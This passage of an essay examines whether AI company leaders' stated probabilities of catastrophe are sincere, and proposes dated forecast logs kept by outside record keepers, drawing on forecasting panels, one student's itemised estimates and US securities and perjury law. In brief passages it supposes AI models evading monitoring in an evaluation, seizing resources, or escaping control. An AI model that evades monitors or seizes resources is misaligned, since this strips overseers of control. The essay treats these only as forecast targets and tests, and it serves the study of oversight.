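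These results count against the idea that executives' claims about AI's abilities are mostly advertising. The leaders erred slightly in the direction that would please investors, but people who believe in their own product would make the same error. Todd's scores don't cover harm, so an executive could have been right about every benchmark while exaggerating the danger.

### Whether near events say anything about catastrophe

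The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of the risks by 2100. This is limited evidence because only 38 questions had been resolved and many had nothing to do with AI. The most and least accurate groups also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so even a real connection would be hard to detect. But the adversarial collaboration also suggests that near-term forecasts and views about 2100 are only weakly related, since knowing what AI will be like in 2030 would leave most of the disagreement about 2100 unresolved.

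Candour about dated forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe either. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less danger of an embarrassing correction. An executive who is scrupulous about forecasts for 2027 because people will check them might still be careless or dishonest about the probability of extinction, which nobody can check.

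Felix, who always states half his real credence, could answer Gita's questions without getting caught. If he privately shared her beliefs, he would say 5% overall, 15% after the report and 4% without it. Those figures also imply a 1 in 11 chance of the report, so he could honestly forecast it at 9% and all his answers would be consistent.

Near-term forecasts can set a rough upper limit on a p(doom), even though they can't confirm it. If a catastrophe by 2036 would almost certainly come after some warning event, such as a company having to spend millions of dollars to disable an AI that was seizing resources, then the catastrophe can't be much more likely than the warning event. An executive who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance therefore has to give the warning event about 25% or more. One who believes 2% but says 25% for publicity would have to inflate the forecasts of many such events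 too, and those forecasts would start to score badly within a few years. The executive could avoid this by claiming that catastrophe will come without warning, but an interviewer can ask for the reasons behind that claim.

The limit is much less useful for exposing an executive who understates the danger. Someone who privately believes the chance of catastrophe is 25% can forecast every warning event honestly, watch several of them happen, and still say the chance is 2%, arguing that people will always react in time.

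## Who would collect repeated forecasts, and how a change would be recorded

Interviewers seldom ask an executive the same question twice, and the volunteers who compile the answers sometimes miscopy them. A forecast log would help with both problems by keeping a dated record of one person's answers to the same questions, with the reasons given for each change. Several organisations already do parts of this work, but mostly with experts or with remarks that executives happened to make in public.

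### What a log would contain

A log for the head of an AI company might hold about ten questions. One would ask for the probability of a defined catastrophe by a fixed date, and another would ask how much of that probability comes from misuse and how much from loss of control. The rest would ask for forecasts of checkable events in the next year or two. The wording would have to stay the same from one forecast to the next. If a question proved badly written, the executive could answer the old and new versions on the same day, so that readers could see how much the new wording changed the answer.

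The executive would answer on dates agreed in advance, such as 1 March and 1 September, because someone who chooses when to answer can wait for a good week or skip the month before a share offering. An outside record keeper would send the questions, date the answers and preserve every old entry, so the executive could correct a mistake only by adding a new entry. The record keeper could also ask for the new figure before showing the old one, to stop the executive from copying it.

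Suppose Hugo and Irene run rival companies. Both answer the question "What is the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, or permanently takes control away from it, before 2040?"

| Date | Executive | Probability | Reason entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Hugo | 20% | Loss of control 14 points, misuse 6. |
| 1 September 2027 | Hugo | 12% | In June an outside evaluator planted 100 attempts by our model to evade monitoring. We caught 96, and I had expected about 60. Loss of control falls to 6 points. Misuse stays at 6. |
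| 1 March 2027 | Irene | 20% | Loss of control 14 points, misuse 6. |
| 1 September 2027 | Irene | 12% | General reassessment of the outlook. |

An auditor can check much of Hugo's entry. The evaluator can confirm the date and the result, and other experts can say whether 96 out of 100 justifies cutting his estimate of the risk from loss of control by more than half. His other answers should also have changed. If in March he gave a 30% chance that some company's model would escape monitoring by the end of 2028, and he still says 30% in September, his explanation looks doubtful. But even if all of this checks out, the auditor can't confirm that Hugo believes 12%. He may have believed 5% all along and waited for a respectable reason to lower his stated figure.

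The auditor can conclude from Irene's entry only that her stated probability fell by 8 points while the question stayed the same. That is not evidence of dishonesty, since hunches change over time. If her company sold shares in August, though, the log contains no other explanation for the fall. The keeper could ask her what would raise the figure back to 20%, and her answer would at least give the next auditor something to check.

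An executive's true reason for changing a forecast may include no new evidence. They might write, "I thought about it again, and 20% was too high." Whoever keeps the log should accept this, because otherwise executives would have to find a pretext in the news.

### A p(doom) with its workings shown

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published something close to a log of his own p(doom), though no outside party maintains it. His two itemised posts on the Effective Altruism Forum give estimates of 2.76% and 17.42%. In each, he goes through the same list of claims that would make doom less likely, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and assigns a probability to nearly every one. He combines these into what he calls his inside view, then adjusts it for other people's opinions.

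| Date | p(doom) | How he reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 2.76% | Inside view of 30.63%, multiplied by three discounts (0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6) |
| By 23 June 2025 | 3.38% | Inside view of 37.5%, same discounts |
| 15 July 2025 | About 8% | Milder discounts (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7) |
| 6 August 2026 | 17.42% | Inside view of 42.22% with 40% of the weight, superforecasters' 0.88% with 60% |

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, applied the discounts because humanity had survived earlier predictions of doom, superforecasters weren't worried, and AI developers and officials didn't seem worried either. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called the argument about developers and officials naive, since people can see a danger and go ahead anyway. He wrote that most of the increase came from this change of method and only a little from new evidence.

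Anyone can check that from the itemised figures. His new inside view would have given 3.8% with the old discounts, and his old inside view would have given 15.5% with the new method, so the new evidence explains between 0.4 and 1.9 points of the 14-point rise. The changes also had opposing effects on the total, which the 17.42% figure alone would not show. Robins became more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, but he raised the chance that people would stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, because recent incidents had alarmed companies and governments before anything catastrophic happened.

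His record also shows why someone should be responsible for keeping the log. The 2026 post gives his previous figure as 3.38% and omits the 8% he reached on the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira's published transcript, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, shows Robins softening his discounts during the conversation, partly because he heard that a former White House security official had endorsed a book about AI extinction. His 2026 figure is a fivefold increase from 3.38% but roughly double 8%. The 2026 post also gives the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe as 25%, "same as before", although the first version of the 2025 post had 50%. The 2025 post was about doom by 2040, while the 2026 post compares his inside view with superforecasters' estimates for 2050.

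A deeper problem with written reasons is that an executive could easily start from a convenient total and then choose parts that produce it. Robins said he already believed his p(doom) was between 1% and 5% before he worked through the list, and one reader suspected that he would have picked different discounts if the result had fallen outside that range. Robins denied setting out to confirm his belief.

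### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of this kind since June 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. According to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. The surveys will continue through 2028. Panellists also explain their forecasts, and their explanations from the first three rounds total 1.7 million words.

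Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The launch post describes them as key technical staff and names no chief executive among them. The institute compares the leaders' public predictions with the panel's medians. For example, Musk agreed in August 2025 with an X user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

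Such comparisons show disagreement, but not that the executives are insincere or even wrong. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Fortune reported that an unreleased OpenAI system solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in April and May 2026, nine months after the original. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants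 stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

Surveys of two different groups could have found the same small rise in the average, but they couldn't have shown that one participant in nine had moved sharply the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of belief from noise. Two rounds are too few for that, because someone whose answer dropped a level in the second round might return to their first answer in a third.

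In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute later published the overall medians as well:

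| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the fairer comparison for Amodei because he predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. His 25% is more than twelve times the experts' overall figure for 2050, but only two and a half times their figure for 2100 with rapid progress. His estimate also covers a broader range of outcomes than theirs, so he may disagree with them mainly about how fast AI will advance.

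The institute has already had to rule on a doubtful case. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this didn't count, because both models were already public. An executive judging their own forecast might have decided otherwise.

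The institute that keeps the forecasts can also misreport them. Its launch post originally said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. A respondent who expected 23% of the panel to choose it would give that answer whether they were 99% sure or barely sure. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error, and the institute corrected the wording.

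The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. He had actually given a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly," with no time span. Even professional forecasters can turn an executive's remark into a different forecast, so the safest course is to have the executive answer a written question directly.

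That article introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. In September, their median forecast was a 6% chance by 2050. Since the forecasts update as events change, they could help an auditor judge whether public news explained Hugo's drop. However, they don't account for what an executive knows about unreleased systems, and the companies under examination built the models.

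### Collections of public remarks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collects statements by company leaders for its AI Safety Index, which grades the companies. The 2025 edition notes that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", and in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". The index also quotes Pichai's remark at the Paris AI summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Four months later, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he called the risk of catastrophe high.

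Pichai may have changed his mind, or he may have been talking about business in Paris and extinction on the podcast. The index preserves his words, but nobody asked him the same question both times. It also contains only what executives chose to say or journalists chose to report, so it can't show when a leader's view stayed the same.

Another collection, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), grades public predictions as hits or misses. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of its 11 predictions and marked only one correct. It selects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to how well executives forecast in general. One of its misses is Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code, which Fortune had judged largely true of Anthropic. If a record keeper writes the question after the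 forecast is made, they can choose which of these verdicts to record.

At a Senate forum on AI in December 2023, participants reportedly had to give both a p(doom) and a "p(hope)". Asking everyone on the same occasion is a good start, and the second number would make it harder to mistake a forecaster's 20% p(doom) for despair. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar on a larger scale when it surveyed a panel about catastrophes and then asked the same panel about benefits. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. A Senate committee could start a log by publishing the forum's answers and asking the same questions every year.

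The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 that companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI. He calls it the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark's estimate was about 90%. No accepted theory gives this probability, whereas Compton's colleagues could use the physics of nuclear reactions. A calculation would still let others criticize the company's assumptions, but its chief executive might not believe the result. A log could record both the company's figure and the executive's, with an explanation for any difference.

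### Where a false statement of belief carries a penalty

An executive who misstates their p(doom) on a podcast usually risks only embarrassment. American law is stricter about registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a lawsuit against a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. The company had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. Pension funds that had bought its shares sued after the government challenged some of those contracts.

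The court held that an honest opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker can be liable for stating an opinion they don't hold, or an honest one that misleads investors about its basis. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

Securities law provides something close to a legal test of sincerity. Suppose a registration statement says, "We believe the chance that our models cause a catastrophe is below 1%," and the chief executive who signed it had just told the board 20%. Investors could argue that the stated belief was false, whether or not a catastrophe ever happened. They would still have to show that the statement was important to a reasonable investor, and they could recover money only if the shares had lost value. The law therefore deters reassurance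 more than exaggeration, because exaggerating a danger usually makes the shares less attractive, though it can raise their price by making the technology seem powerful.

A company can avoid most of this by giving no number. Filings routinely list dangers, because leaving out an important one can bring a lawsuit, so a paragraph about catastrophe shows little about how likely the signatories think it is. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its registration statement to say that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The amendment states a belief in a document where insincerity can be costly, but "expect" could mean 55% or 95%. It also concerns the speed of progress, so it can't be compared with Amodei's 25% p(doom).

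Sworn testimony comes closer still to testing sincerity, because federal perjury law covers a witness who wilfully states under oath something important that they do not believe to be true. If a senator asked an executive for a p(doom) under oath, the executive could face a criminal penalty for deliberately giving a number they did not believe.

When Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the chairman quoted his old warning about the end of humanity and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the technology could go "quite wrong", a claim as hard to contradict as "not zero".

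The other statements to Congress in the Future of Life Institute's index are mostly about policy or particular dangers. Amodei warned in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years. Altman asked for federal licensing that year, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He may have come to see the danger as smaller or the rules as more harmful. If he had given a probability under oath at each hearing, the senators could have asked him which of these explained his change in position.

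Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove what the witness believed. Private messages might do it, and so might a log.

### Lawyers, panic and refusal

Company lawyers would have good reason to oppose logs, because an entry of 25% could become evidence against reassuring statements in the company's filings. If they couldn't prevent the log, they would probably write the executive's answers, which might be "10%, no change" twice a year. Amodei gave his 25% figure in reply to a question on stage, and a written procedure might have produced a much vaguer answer. The log's keeper could reduce scripting by having the executive answer some questions aloud, without notes, and by changing the conditional forecasts each time while keeping the main question fixed. A scripted figure would still commit the company to something, but it would be weaker evidence of what its chief executive believes.

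A published figure could also frighten people. Hubinger's "more than 10%" did so without being part of a log, partly because many readers had never seen such a number from someone inside a laboratory. A regular series might be less startling, although a sudden jump from 10% to 40% would be front-page news and could move share prices within minutes.

If governments acted on executives' forecasts, executives would start adjusting them to suit their interests. For example, if a rule imposed extra inspections above 10%, many would answer 9%. Attaching no consequences to the number would remove this incentive, but executives would then face no penalty for a false answer.

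As a compromise, the keeper could collect forecasts confidentially and publish them under the executive's name after, say, two years. The Federal Reserve similarly releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. A shorter delay would suit AI, since some executives expect the most dangerous period to come within five years. The delay would remove much of the immediate reward for frightening or soothing an audience. Readers could also eventually compare each confidential figure with what the executive was saying in public that month.

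The keeper could prove that nobody had altered an entry by publishing a digital fingerprint of it on the day it was recorded. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one character would produce a different code. The keeper would first need to add a long random string to the entry. Otherwise anyone could discover the forecast by computing the fingerprint of each percentage from "0%" to "100%" and seeing which one matched.

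A court can order the keeper to hand over the log, even if the keeper promised confidentiality. Anonymity works better in large groups. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes individual economists' forecasts without their names, and separately lists most of the people who take part. With only five heads of AI companies, readers would soon work out who made each forecast from the written reasons.

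Executives could still refuse to answer. Whoever keeps the record can note the refusal and ask again on the next date, but a refusal, like the answer "not zero", is weak evidence of a hidden belief. Company boards have more leverage than outsiders. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and publishes dated probabilities of his own, could ask Altman the same question every six months and record the answers in the minutes.

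The outside assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI let in in late 2026 could be better than a survey organisation at keeping the log, because they work closer to the evidence. If Hugo wrote that monitoring had caught 96 out of 100 attempts, an assessor inside his company could look at the test, including the four attempts that got through. They might also notice if the research staff were planning for a much higher risk than the log showed. But an assessor needs the company's permission to be there, so the agreement would have to let them publish the entries on schedule even if the executive regretted them.
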